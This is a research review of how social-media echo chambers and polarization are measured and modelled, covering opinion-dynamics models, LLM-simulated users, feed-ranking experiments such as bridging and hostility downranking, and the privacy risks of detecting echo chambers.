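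To measure attitudes, a program picked out keywords from each post and looked up their pleasantness ratings in a list of about 20,000 words. In the discrimination data, echo chamber members used more neutral words about racism, fascism and police shootings than other users did. Cau and colleagues suggest that members may condemn these things less, but acknowledge that the scores alone cannot clearly distinguish echo chambers from other communities.

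The scores also describe how people write about a topic, not how they feel about their group. "We protect each other" and "They protect each other" would get the same score, although only the first is about the writer's own group. A measure of in-group attitudes would have to identify who "we" and "they" refer to.

Status is just as easy to misread. Jesse Klaver, a Dutch politician, received more than 1,400 mentions in the Zwarte Piet data but did not appear in the repost graph. Someone ranking users by reposts would miss him, but using mentions instead could lead them to mistake criticism for influence. Opponents of Zwarte Piet made up 72 per cent of the 320 users who attracted the most hostility. Random walk controversy identifies prominent users by their number of edges, so using it on a mention graph could mean treating the users a group attacks most as its leaders.

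A norm against dissent is even harder to observe, because a successful one leaves no dissenting posts to count. Stormfront's moderators deleted opposing views from the six other sections in the study. A researcher who collected those pages afterwards would have seen near-unanimous agreement, but could not have told from the posts whether members agreed, kept quiet for fear of a ban, or had their objections deleted. Collecting the pages repeatedly could capture some posts before they were deleted, but not objections that members never posted.

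### Similar friends or persuasive friends

According to many accounts of echo chambers, members influence each other. To test this, a researcher might check whether people share a rumour more often after their friends have shared it. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) explain why such a pattern is weak evidence of influence. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Ian may have copied Joey, or the two may have become friends because both like taking risks.

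A small example shows the problem. Suppose half of all people distrust doctors, and friends always share the same attitude towards them. Each week, people who distrust doctors have an 80 per cent chance of sharing a rumour about vaccines, and everyone else has a 20 per cent chance. Nobody influences anybody. If Joey shared the rumour last week, there is an 80 per cent chance that he distrusts doctors, and so that Ian does too. Ian's chance of sharing it this week is therefore

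$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

If Joey did not share it, Ian's chance is only 0.32. Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's, even though it has no effect on him.

Now suppose that friendships form at random and attitudes to doctors don't matter, but people copy their friends. Ian has a 68 per cent chance of sharing the rumour if Joey shared it the week before, and a 32 per cent chance otherwise. The same comparison gives the same numbers as in the first case, but deleting Joey's post would now make Ian less likely to share the rumour, whereas before it would have made no difference.

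Accounting for Ian's own history does not solve the problem. In the first case, when Ian shared the rumour last week, his chance of sharing it again is 76 per cent if Joey shared it and 50 per cent if Joey did not. One week of Ian's behaviour gives only partial information about his attitude, and Joey's behaviour gives more.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that if a hidden trait affects both friendships and behaviour, observational data cannot identify friends' influence on behaviour without strong assumptions. Measuring the trait helps if the measurements capture either everything about it that affects behaviour or everything about it that affects friendships. An unusually careful study that matched users on 46 characteristics could still have missed something relevant.

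The direction of a friendship does not prove that one friend influences the other either. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, any influence would probably run mainly from Joey to Ian. But when Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people 5,000 times with no influence at all, behaviour still appeared to spread more strongly in the expected direction in about 77 per cent of the runs.

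Influence can also make a trait seem to affect people's choices when it doesn't. In another simulation, people with the same trait tended to be friends. Everyone started with a random choice between two options, then copied their friends. The choices became associated with the trait, although it had no effect on them, and the association even reversed during a single run. Two groups in a social graph could similarly end up with opposite opinions just because they happened to copy different people.

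Experiments are the clearest way to separate influence from homophily, because the researcher decides who sees what. The study of rain and Facebook moods used the weather in a similar way. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest estimating the largest effect that homophily could produce alone, or using communities in the network as a stand-in for the hidden trait. Without such methods, researchers cannot tell whether a closed group made its members extreme or they already held extreme views when they joined. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* adds that the existence of a closed group does not show that its members wanted similar company or that an algorithm brought them together.

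### Polarization through sorting

Petter Törnberg, in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), argues that digital media polarize people by connecting them beyond their local surroundings. When people interact locally, opponents on one question can be allies on another. Contact over longer distances aligns their disagreements with party, a process known as sorting. The traditional explanation is instead that echo chambers polarize people by isolating them, so that those who never meet opposing views become more convinced of their own.

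Suppose two towns each have 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans. People copy their neighbours, so everyone in the first town drives a pickup truck and everyone in the second drives a small car. A person's vehicle doesn't indicate their party. Then people go online and start copying members of their own party from both towns, until all the Republicans drive pickups and all the Democrats drive small cars. There are as many of each vehicle as before, and every act of copying made two people more alike. But Democrats and Republicans in the same town now have less in common, and a person's vehicle now indicates their party.

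No one in this example argues with an opponent or reacts against one. Keuchenius and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which hostile contact strengthens each group's identity. Conflict with outsiders increases solidarity within the group, which in turn feeds the conflict. The two processes could occur together. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg compares social media to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and come into conflict.

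If isolation causes division, contact with the other side should reduce it. Experiments that changed what people saw have had mixed results. In one experiment included in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, seeing opposing news on Facebook reduced affective polarization. This is evidence that contact doesn't always backfire, but the result is still compatible with sorting, because in Törnberg's model individual contacts can bring people closer while society as a whole divides.

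None of these experiments tests sorting well, because sorting would take years and affect the whole population, including the control group. The Dutch data fit the conflict account better than the isolation account, because the two camps had plenty of contact and most of it was hostile. But the data cover only one dispute, so they don't show whether the same people also opposed each other in other disputes.

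To test that, researchers could build signed networks for several issues. *Unpacking polarization* distinguishes antagonism, which can be a normal part of democratic politics, from the alignment of many conflicts along one dividing line. If two people on opposite sides of one evenly split issue have a 50 per cent chance of being on opposite sides of another, the conflicts cut across each other. If the chance is close to 100 per cent, they are aligned. If digital media cause sorting, alignment should also increase as people gain more distant contacts, though researchers would still have to rule out other causes.

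Isolation therefore seems a weak general explanation of polarization, but the case for sorting is still mostly theoretical. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg describes the model as a simulation that tries to capture a mechanism. A simulation can show that long-distance contact could produce sorting, but not how much of the sorting in a real country was caused by such contact.

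### Silent users, several accounts and private chats

No account was needed to read the Stormfront sections that Bright and colleagues studied. The rehearsed rebuttals may have most affected people who only read the forum, but the study could include only those who posted. Other studies also exclude many of the less active posters. Keuchenius and colleagues left out the 38 per cent of users whose stance they could not classify, three quarters of whom had only one post or repost. Excluding these users makes the labels more reliable, but the results describe the people who post most.

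One person can also have several accounts. If users 1, 2 and 3 in the network of two triangles all belong to the same campaigner, they will express the same views and may repost each other constantly. A detector could mistake these accounts for an echo chamber of three people.

A person's contacts may be spread across several platforms. *Who Talks to Whom*, by Li and Chen, examines reply networks on BlueSky, Mastodon and Truth Social. Studying several platforms matters more as people with different politics move to different sites, creating what some researchers call "echo platforms". But comparing separate networks does not show which accounts belong to the same person.

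Private messages may contain the ties that matter most. If 20 campaigners plan their posts in a WhatsApp group and then argue with opponents on X, the public graph shows 20 people with many outside contacts, but not the group chat where they tell each other whom to believe. Hartmann and colleagues list instant messaging among the subjects that echo chamber research has neglected. Researchers have good reason to be careful with private chats, because one member's consent to share a chat does not cover the other members.

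Social media data also leave out offline ties. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* finds that physical proximity to a party's supporters is a better predictor of how Americans vote than online ties are. This suggests that a graph of follows and replies misses a politically important part of people's social lives. It does not prove that neighbours change each other's votes, since people may choose to live near others like themselves.

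### Categories from American politics

Much of the research comes from the United States, where two parties dominate and a left-right or Democrat-Republican label often summarizes a person's politics fairly well. Hartmann and colleagues call for more studies of countries with several major parties. Their review included only publications in English, which may make the American focus look stronger than it is.

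A label may not suit every topic, even within one dataset. Cau and colleagues classified users as pro-Trump, anti-Trump or neutral, but the discussions they analysed included Canadian politics and the war in Syria. Two people who dislike Trump could disagree about either subject. The members of a community with high purity by this measure might therefore disagree widely about the topic they are discussing.

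People can also share an enemy without belonging to the same group. *‘Them’ without ‘us’* studies these negative identities in Brazil, where someone may strongly reject one political camp without identifying with another. A detector with two labels would put everyone who rejects that camp on the same side, even though they may share no loyalty and trust each other no more than they trust anyone else.

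### Linking surveys to platform data

Surveys and interviews could fill some of these gaps if researchers linked participants' answers to their accounts, with their consent. The recent study of values on X did something similar. Martel and colleagues combined field experiments with a survey, but the survey had different participants, so it could not show why particular users had blocked the experimental accounts.

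| Missing fact | What a linked survey could ask | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of outsiders | Whether people believe a claim when an outsider makes it | The views of people who refuse to take part |
| Group identity | Which groups people feel part of, and which they reject | Whether they answer honestly |
| Norms against dissent | Whether people have held back an opinion | What moderators deleted before anyone saved it |
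| Silent reading | Which communities people read without posting | Reading they forget, unless software records it |
| Ties elsewhere | Which other accounts, chats and friends matter to them | What those contacts say in private |
| Influence | When people formed their opinions and friendships | Whether a hidden trait explains both |

A survey could measure distrust with a small experiment. Researchers would show members of a suspected echo chamber a set of claims, randomly attributing each one to a member or an outsider. If people believed 70 per cent of the claims from members but only 30 per cent of the same claims from outsiders, the trust gap would be 40 percentage points. Comparing this with the gap in ordinary communities would show whether it was unusual. The researchers could also describe some of the outsiders as having a good record of accuracy. A gap that persisted even for these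 outsiders would be much closer to what Nguyen means by an echo chamber than any number of missing network connections.

The main difficulty is recruitment. People who distrust outsiders may well distrust universities, so those with the largest trust gaps could be the least likely to join a study. Recruitment is even harder when the group is small. Pratelli and colleagues found 473 users in echo chambers in the Italian vaccination debate. If 5 per cent of them agreed to take part, a study would have about 24 participants, probably the most trusting of the 473.

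## Recommenders and detectors built on psychological and social theory

Researchers use mathematical models and simulated users to study how changing a platform's feed would affect people's opinions, and some have tested new ranking rules in real feeds. Surveys can measure whom people trust, but not this effect. Models are good for working out what a theory implies, but they are much weaker evidence that the theory is true, because many of their results follow directly from the rules the researchers chose.

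### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

The tests of JECHO used the Friedkin–Johnsen model to simulate opinions. In this model, each user i has an inner opinion s between −1 and 1 that never changes, and an expressed opinion z that does. At each step, users average their own inner opinion with what their contacts last expressed:

$$z_i(t) = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j(t-1)}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here w is the strength of the tie between two users. Suppose two users have inner opinions of 1 and −1 and a tie of strength 1. The first user's expressed opinion moves from 1 to 0, then to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and eventually settles at 1/3. For any tie strength, the two users settle at z and −z, where z = (1 − wz)/(1 + w). Solving for z gives

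$$z = \frac{1}{1+2w}$$

In the simplest form of the filter bubble argument, a platform weakens the tie from 1 to 0.1 and the users' opinions move apart, from 0.33 and −0.33 to 0.83 and −0.83.

Contact can only pull these two users together, because an average always lies between the numbers that go into it. The basic model therefore cannot reproduce the result of Bail and colleagues' experiment, in which Republicans became more conservative after an invitation to follow a liberal account. If each user instead averaged in the opposite of what the other said, the two would stay at 1 and −1 however strong the tie.

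Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, note that the Friedkin–Johnsen model is one of the few opinion models validated on small and medium-sized groups. This supports applying it to a committee or a circle of friends, but it is weaker evidence that the model fits millions of strangers, many of whom doubt each other's honesty.

### A platform that reduces disagreement

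*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) adds a "network administrator" to the model, to represent a platform that shows people content they agree with. Users first settle on their expressed opinions. The administrator then changes the tie strengths to reduce disagreement between connected users, and the two steps repeat. The administrator can't change the ties by more than a set amount and must keep each user's total contact the same.

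Chitra and Musco ran this on the two networks of about 550 Twitter and Reddit users that JECHO's developers also used. When the administrator could change the ties by up to half their overall size, polarization rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, the disagreement that the administrator was trying to reduce also rose, unless even larger changes were allowed.

The 700-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds. Polarization here is the sum of the squared distances from the average opinion, so opinions ended up about 26 times as far from the average as before. Since opinions can't go beyond −1 or 1, the typical distance must have started below 0.04, which means the simulated Reddit users were almost unanimous before the administrator did anything.

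The way Chitra and Musco estimated inner opinions also made a large increase likely. They treated the measured opinions as the point where the model had settled, then ran the rule backwards:

$$s_i = z_i + \sum_j w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)$$

The average Reddit user in the data has about 32 contacts. If all ties have a strength of 1, a user whose measured opinion is just 0.05 above the contacts' average gets an inner opinion at least 1.6 higher than the measured one, which Chitra and Musco then cap at 1. A slight difference in the tone of someone's posts can thus become a hidden extreme view that only constant contact with others moderates, and that emerges when the right ties are weakened. These hidden views are even less believable because the measured opinions came from sentiment, not stance.

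Chitra and Musco also proved a more general result about networks with two opposing groups, whose inner opinions are 1 and −1. If the average user has k contacts in the other group, expressed opinions settle at around 1/(1 + 2k) and −1/(1 + 2k), the same formula as for two users. The number of contacts within the group makes no difference. With ten contacts in the other group, opinions are only about 0.05 from neutral. Halving those contacts to five moves opinions to only about 0.09 from neutral, but more than triples polarization.

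They call this state "fragile consensus". The prediction seems wrong for politics, where many committed partisans have ten acquaintances in the other party. The model may still describe how people adjust what they say around others.

They propose adding a penalty that discourages the administrator from concentrating a user's contact on a few people. With this penalty, polarization rose by at most 4 per cent and disagreement by at most 5 per cent. This shows that the two goals need not conflict in the model, but a real platform aims to keep people scrolling, which is different from aiming to make them agree.

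### Confirmation bias and selective listening

Other models include the tendency to favour what one already believes. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, simulated people who rate recommended items. If m is the match between a user's interests and an item, from −1 to 1, the basic probability of a positive rating is

$$P = \frac{(1+m)^\beta}{(1+m)^\beta + (1-m)^\beta}$$

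β is the strength of confirmation bias. For an item with a match of 0.5, the probability is 75 per cent if β is 1 and over 99 per cent if β is 5. The user's interests then shift towards items with positive ratings and away from the rest, and the recommender uses the new interests to choose the next items.

Tang and colleagues conclude that users inevitably form echo chambers and become more similar, but their proofs assume that recommendations ignore what the user's friends like and that users have no general tendency to rate items kindly or harshly. Under these conditions, the setting for how personalised the recommendations are drops out of the equation behind the proofs, and interests grow fastest in the categories with the most items. If 6,000 of 10,000 items are films and 2,000 are books, interest in films grows three times as fast as interest in books. The result is therefore due to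 the mix of items in the catalogue and is not evidence against personalisation.

The simulations are more informative about personalisation because they vary it directly. On data from Ciao and Epinions, two review sites, stronger personalisation and stronger confirmation bias both reduced the variety of recommendations. But Tang and colleagues use "echo chamber" to mean a loss of variety for one user, which this report calls a filter bubble, and their model does not include distrust.

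They also tested four remedies. Reordering each list for variety worked best on Ciao, where it raised the variety of categories by 15 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Giving less weight to friends with extreme interests reduced polarization more but lowered accuracy by 8 per cent. Accuracy was measured against simulated interests, so these losses may not carry over to real users.

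*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) uses a bounded-confidence model, in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. Each of 500 simulated users starts with a random opinion between −1 and 1 and follows about 15 others. Users move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion. Sometimes they unfollow someone they disagree with and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with.

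These rules make some separation inevitable, because users only replace contacts they disagree with by ones they agree with, and two camps whose opinions are more than 0.45 apart can no longer influence each other directly. The network separated even with random recommendations. The rules determine the order of events less directly. When people changed their opinions and their contacts at comparable rates, recommending posts with similar opinions tended to separate the network first and polarize opinions later. When the recommendations were instead people with shared contacts, opinions more often polarized before the network separated.

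Reposting also made polarization more likely. When the network separated first, opinions almost always reached consensus if nobody reposted, but many runs ended in polarization if people did. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms change their approach as a debate develops, for example by making reposts less visible early on. Platforms would need to estimate everyone's opinions and know which stage a debate had reached, and the researchers say their measures must first be calibrated against real data.

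The 0.45 limit is a step towards modelling distrust, but it depends on how far apart two opinions are, not on who is speaking, which matters most in Nguyen's echo chambers. A user in this model would believe a stranger with a similar view and ignore an old friend with a distant one.

### Simulated users that write posts

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, replaced the formulas with language models. They gave 500 simulated users biographies based on respondents to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user saw a feed and could either post about a news headline or repost something. The user could also follow someone new. Half the feed came from accounts the user followed and half from widely reposted posts by others.

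In the resulting network, about 92 per cent of follows were within a party (an E-I index of −0.84). The most popular tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. Strong partisans attracted slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a company would be likely to accept:

- Showing the posts from strangers in chronological order spread attention far more evenly. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. It did not reduce the separation between the parties, and it strengthened the link between extreme views and popularity.
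- Giving less visibility to widely reposted posts also spread attention, but less so.
- Promoting posts from the other party changed very little, because users still engaged mostly with their own side.
- Promoting posts that a program rated as empathetic or well reasoned moved the E-I index to −0.74, or about 13 per cent of links across parties instead of 8. It also concentrated attention on fewer posts.
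- Hiding follower and repost counts had little effect on the structure of the network.
- Hiding biographies when users decided whom to follow had little effect either.

They conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their basic version includes one, which promotes widely reposted posts. The chronological version is better evidence, because the parties stayed just as separate without that promotion.

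The simulation had no rule that users should follow their own party, so the separation is not built in as it is in the bounded-confidence model. But language models learn from text full of partisan stereotypes, and a model playing a Republican may produce a caricature. The pattern also appeared with two other language models, but those could have learned the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg describe their findings as a starting point. The simulation measures whom users follow, so it can't show whether any of the changes would make opponents like or trust each other more.

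Researchers can use simulated users to choose which designs are worth an expensive test on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test several ways of promoting reliable news in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. Adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raised the share of likes, reposts and other actions that involved news from 1.1 to 7.6 per cent. Placing the two posts at or near the top raised it to 40.8 per cent.

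The researchers checked the simulated effect of adding news against an experiment on people, and both pointed in the same direction. They did not check the effect of position in this way, although it was much larger. The simulated users processed all 40 posts at once, whereas a person scrolls and may stop at any moment. The position effect may have arisen because the language model gave extra weight to the beginning of its input.

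### Recommenders that model the user's mind

Lex and colleagues introduced the term "psychology-informed recommender systems" in 2021. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists three types. Cognition-inspired systems draw on models of processes such as memory, personality-aware systems use a person's traits, and affect-aware systems use emotion or satisfaction. A music service could use a model of forgetting to guess which old favourites a listener would enjoy hearing again.

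Hasan and Bunescu (2025), in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, distinguish between systems that respond to attitudes, emotions and moods, and call for more precise terms than everyday language offers. The distinction matters for politics because dislike of a party can last for decades, a bad mood for an afternoon, and anger at a post for a minute. A recommender that treats brief anger as a lasting interest could fill someone's feed with more of what angered them.

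These systems mostly aim to personalise better, so there is no reason to expect them to expose users in an echo chamber to other views. They could easily reinforce the echo chamber by showing angry people more content that angers them. They also rely on inferring users' feelings from posts, which are poor evidence of what people feel. Asking users what they want to see would be more accurate and less intrusive.

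### Ranking by approval across groups

Instead of modelling each user's mind, a platform can promote posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Researchers call this bridging. Suppose a platform has these approval figures for two posts:

| Post | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
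| Report on a new hospital | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Ranking by the average puts the attack first, while ranking by the lower of the two sides' figures puts the hospital first, although fewer people like it overall. Using the lower figure favours content that neither side rejects, without requiring anyone to read the harshest critics on the other side.

The rule's main drawback is that it can give a justified complaint a low rank. Only one party might approve of a post about the mistreatment of a small minority, and campaigns for equal rights have often been unpopular with one side for years. The rule also protects only the groups its designers included. If those groups are two American parties, a post that every independent voter dislikes could still rank first.

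### Scoring posts for partisan hostility

A platform can also look for hostility in the text itself. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turn a measure that political scientists already use into written instructions for human raters, then turn those instructions into prompts for a language model. The model's scores become part of the ranking. This is more transparent than training a program on clicks, because anyone can read the instructions and dispute them.

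Their measure covers eight things:

1. hostility towards the other party
2. support for undemocratic practices
3. support for partisan violence
4. support for undemocratic candidates
5. opposition to cooperation between the parties
6. social distrust
7. social distance from the other side
8. biased evaluation of politicised facts

Readers may well disagree about whether all eight are harmful. Someone can refuse to compromise on slavery or the right to vote and still be strongly committed to democracy. A platform also has to take a position on what the facts are in order to detect biased evaluation of them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that feeds should reflect a plurality of values and suggest that users could help choose them. Letting each user switch the score on or off would avoid imposing one set of values, but the most hostile users would be the least likely to switch it on.

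### A ten-day test on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on real feeds. They recruited Democrats and Republicans in the United States who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. A browser extension reordered the feeds without X's cooperation. A political post counted as hostile if a language model found at least four of the eight attitudes in it.

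The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal feeds followed by seven days of changed ones. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in a trial that moved hostile posts down and 529 were in a trial that added more. Each trial had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
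|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these differences in feelings were statistically significant, but by the day after the trial there was no significant difference in emotions. These results are better evidence about felt emotion than counts of angry words, because the researchers asked people how they felt while they were scrolling.

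Removing hostile posts and adding them had opposite effects, which makes it more likely that the posts were the cause. The size of the effect is less certain. In the first trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for warmth on the day after ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two trials also don't show that larger changes in exposure have larger effects. Judging by the average number of posts people viewed, the first trial removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the second added about four, yet the effects were similar in size.

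Piccardi and colleagues compare the change of about two points with three years of rising hostility between the American parties. The comparison helps to show the size of the change, but a rating taken a day later doesn't show that the intervention undid that three-year rise, and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

The study does not settle whether such a ranking would reduce engagement too much for platforms, as many critics expect. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But in the first trial people reposted 0.46 per cent of posts, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group, and liked 4.2 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent. These drops could be chance, but if they were real, a company would care about losing more than a third of its reposts.

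The results can be reconciled with Nyhan and colleagues' null result on Facebook, because that experiment moved all kinds of posts from like-minded sources, whereas this one targeted hostile political posts. Political posts also made up about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw, far more than in a typical Facebook feed.

### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up so far. From September 2024 to February 2025, it compared five alternative rankings with the normal feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers picked three of the rankings through a competition and added two of their own. The table shows each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

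| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals held typically conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
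| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Part of that change came from people liking their own party less, which some people will not consider an improvement.

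This effect is real if the statistics are right, but it is tiny. It is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so their null result is compatible with it. The result was only just significant at the 5 per cent level and was one of ten main outcomes. The researchers found no effect on empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

The differences between the rankings are hard to interpret, because all five estimates were in the same direction and each was based on only about 1,400 participants. Ranking posts by approval across groups, which perhaps has the clearest theory behind it, has not yet produced a significant result on its own. Promoting civil posts had a significant effect only when combined with demoting hostile ones. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an outside assessment that relies on this experiment,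 rates the evidence for promoting civil posts as "Emergent".

The experiment measured engagement in more detail than Piccardi and colleagues could. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, except with Diverse Approval, which reduced time there. So a less hostile feed doesn't always reduce time on a platform, but the paper's subtitle claim of less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" is true of only one of the three platforms. People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

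Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because their extension didn't work on phones and because people who see less hostility may share less of it. Both reasons are plausible, but a company might also implement the idea half-heartedly, or abandon it when the worse experiences showed up in its own surveys.

### How ranking changes what people post

Milli and colleagues object that feed experiments miss any effect of ranking on what people write, and the same objection applies to these tests. Clementson made a similar argument in November 2026 in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. If ranking gradually changes the supply of posts, it could do serious harm over several years even if its effects on readers over a few months are weak.

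Suppose politicians attacked their opponents in 20 of every 100 posts before a platform ranked posts by engagement, and now do so in 40. If an experiment gives half its users a chronological feed, those users will still see about 40 attacks in every 100 political posts. If the other half see 45 in the ranked feed, the experiment measures the effect of the five extra attacks but not the effect of the 20 added since ranking began, which both groups see.

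*Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. This is good evidence that attacks are rewarded, but it does not yet show that politicians respond to the reward. They may attack because donors like it or because an election is near. Attacks would probably attract attention in a chronological feed too.

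A platform could test Clementson's argument by randomising authors instead of readers. It could give extra visibility to constructive posts by a random half of politicians, then compare what the two groups wrote over the next year. If the argument is right, the group given extra visibility should gradually write more constructive posts.

Stray and colleagues hope that new rankings that reward constructive posts would lead politicians and journalists to write more of them. But writers could also learn to get a high rank without becoming any less hostile. A senator who finds that "traitors" lowers a post's rank can write "our patriotic friends" and rely on followers to recognize the sarcasm.

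### What a theory-based detector would add

Most detectors treat frequent contact as a sign of openness. One way to separate contact from trust in the Friedkin–Johnsen model is to make the strength of a tie the product of the two. Suppose the two users with inner opinions of 1 and −1 have a contact level of 1 but a trust level of only 0.1. Their tie has a strength of 0.1, and their expressed opinions settle at 0.83 and −0.83. A detector that used only contact would predict 0.33 and −0.33.

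The model also predicts that doubling contact between these two would bring them only to 0.71 and −0.71, whereas raising trust to 0.5 would bring them to 0.5 and −0.5. The model is simple, and contact never backfires in it, but it shows why a detector needs information about trust before anyone can use it to choose a remedy.

Researchers could build such a detector in stages:

1. Find candidate groups from shared stances and ties, and keep groups that have a lot of hostile contact with outsiders.
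2. Label hostile replies by whether they dispute a claim or attack the speaker's honesty.
3. Measure the trust gap in each group, and in ordinary groups for comparison, by surveying consenting members.
4. Test whether the labelled replies predict the survey answers of people whom the researchers did not use to develop the method.

The survey would supply the ground truth about trust that existing detectors lack. Such a detector would directly measure what Wang and colleagues call cognitive isolation, instead of inferring it from ties or content. If the replies predicted trust badly, that result would also be useful, because it would mean that public text could not replace asking people.

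Knowing about trust would also help a recommender treat epistemic bubbles and echo chambers differently. Exposure to other views may be enough in a bubble, but people in an echo chamber might listen only to somebody on their own side. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking is based on this idea. It had no significant effect on its own when Stray and colleagues tested it on users in general, but it has not been fairly tested on people with a large trust gap.

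### The risks of profiling opinions and feelings

The designs differ in how much personal information they require. A hostility score describes a post, so a platform can use it without estimating the reader's politics. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's estimates about average Democrats and Republicans. A detector of distrust, or a recommender that responds to moods, would have to store sensitive inferences about named individuals. European Union data protection law gives political opinions special protection.

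Even an accurate detector would often flag the wrong people. If 2 per cent of a million users are in an echo chamber, a detector that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 incorrectly. Nearly three quarters of the people flagged would not be in an echo chamber.

Correct guesses could do more harm. A government that deserves distrust could use a list of the people who distrust official sources, and that list would include the anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany whom Nguyen gives as an example. An advertiser or a campaign could use the same list to find people who will believe anything from a speaker they trust.

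Researchers can avoid much of this risk by asking for consent, reporting results for groups, and deleting individual scores, but participants' consent does not cover everyone whose posts appear in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues' extension sent each participant's feed to a remote server for scoring. The experiment required this, but it meant processing posts by people who had never heard of the study. On a platform, it is safer to score posts and leave people unlabelled unless a test shows that the benefit of labelling them justifies the danger, and no such test exists yet for echo chambers.
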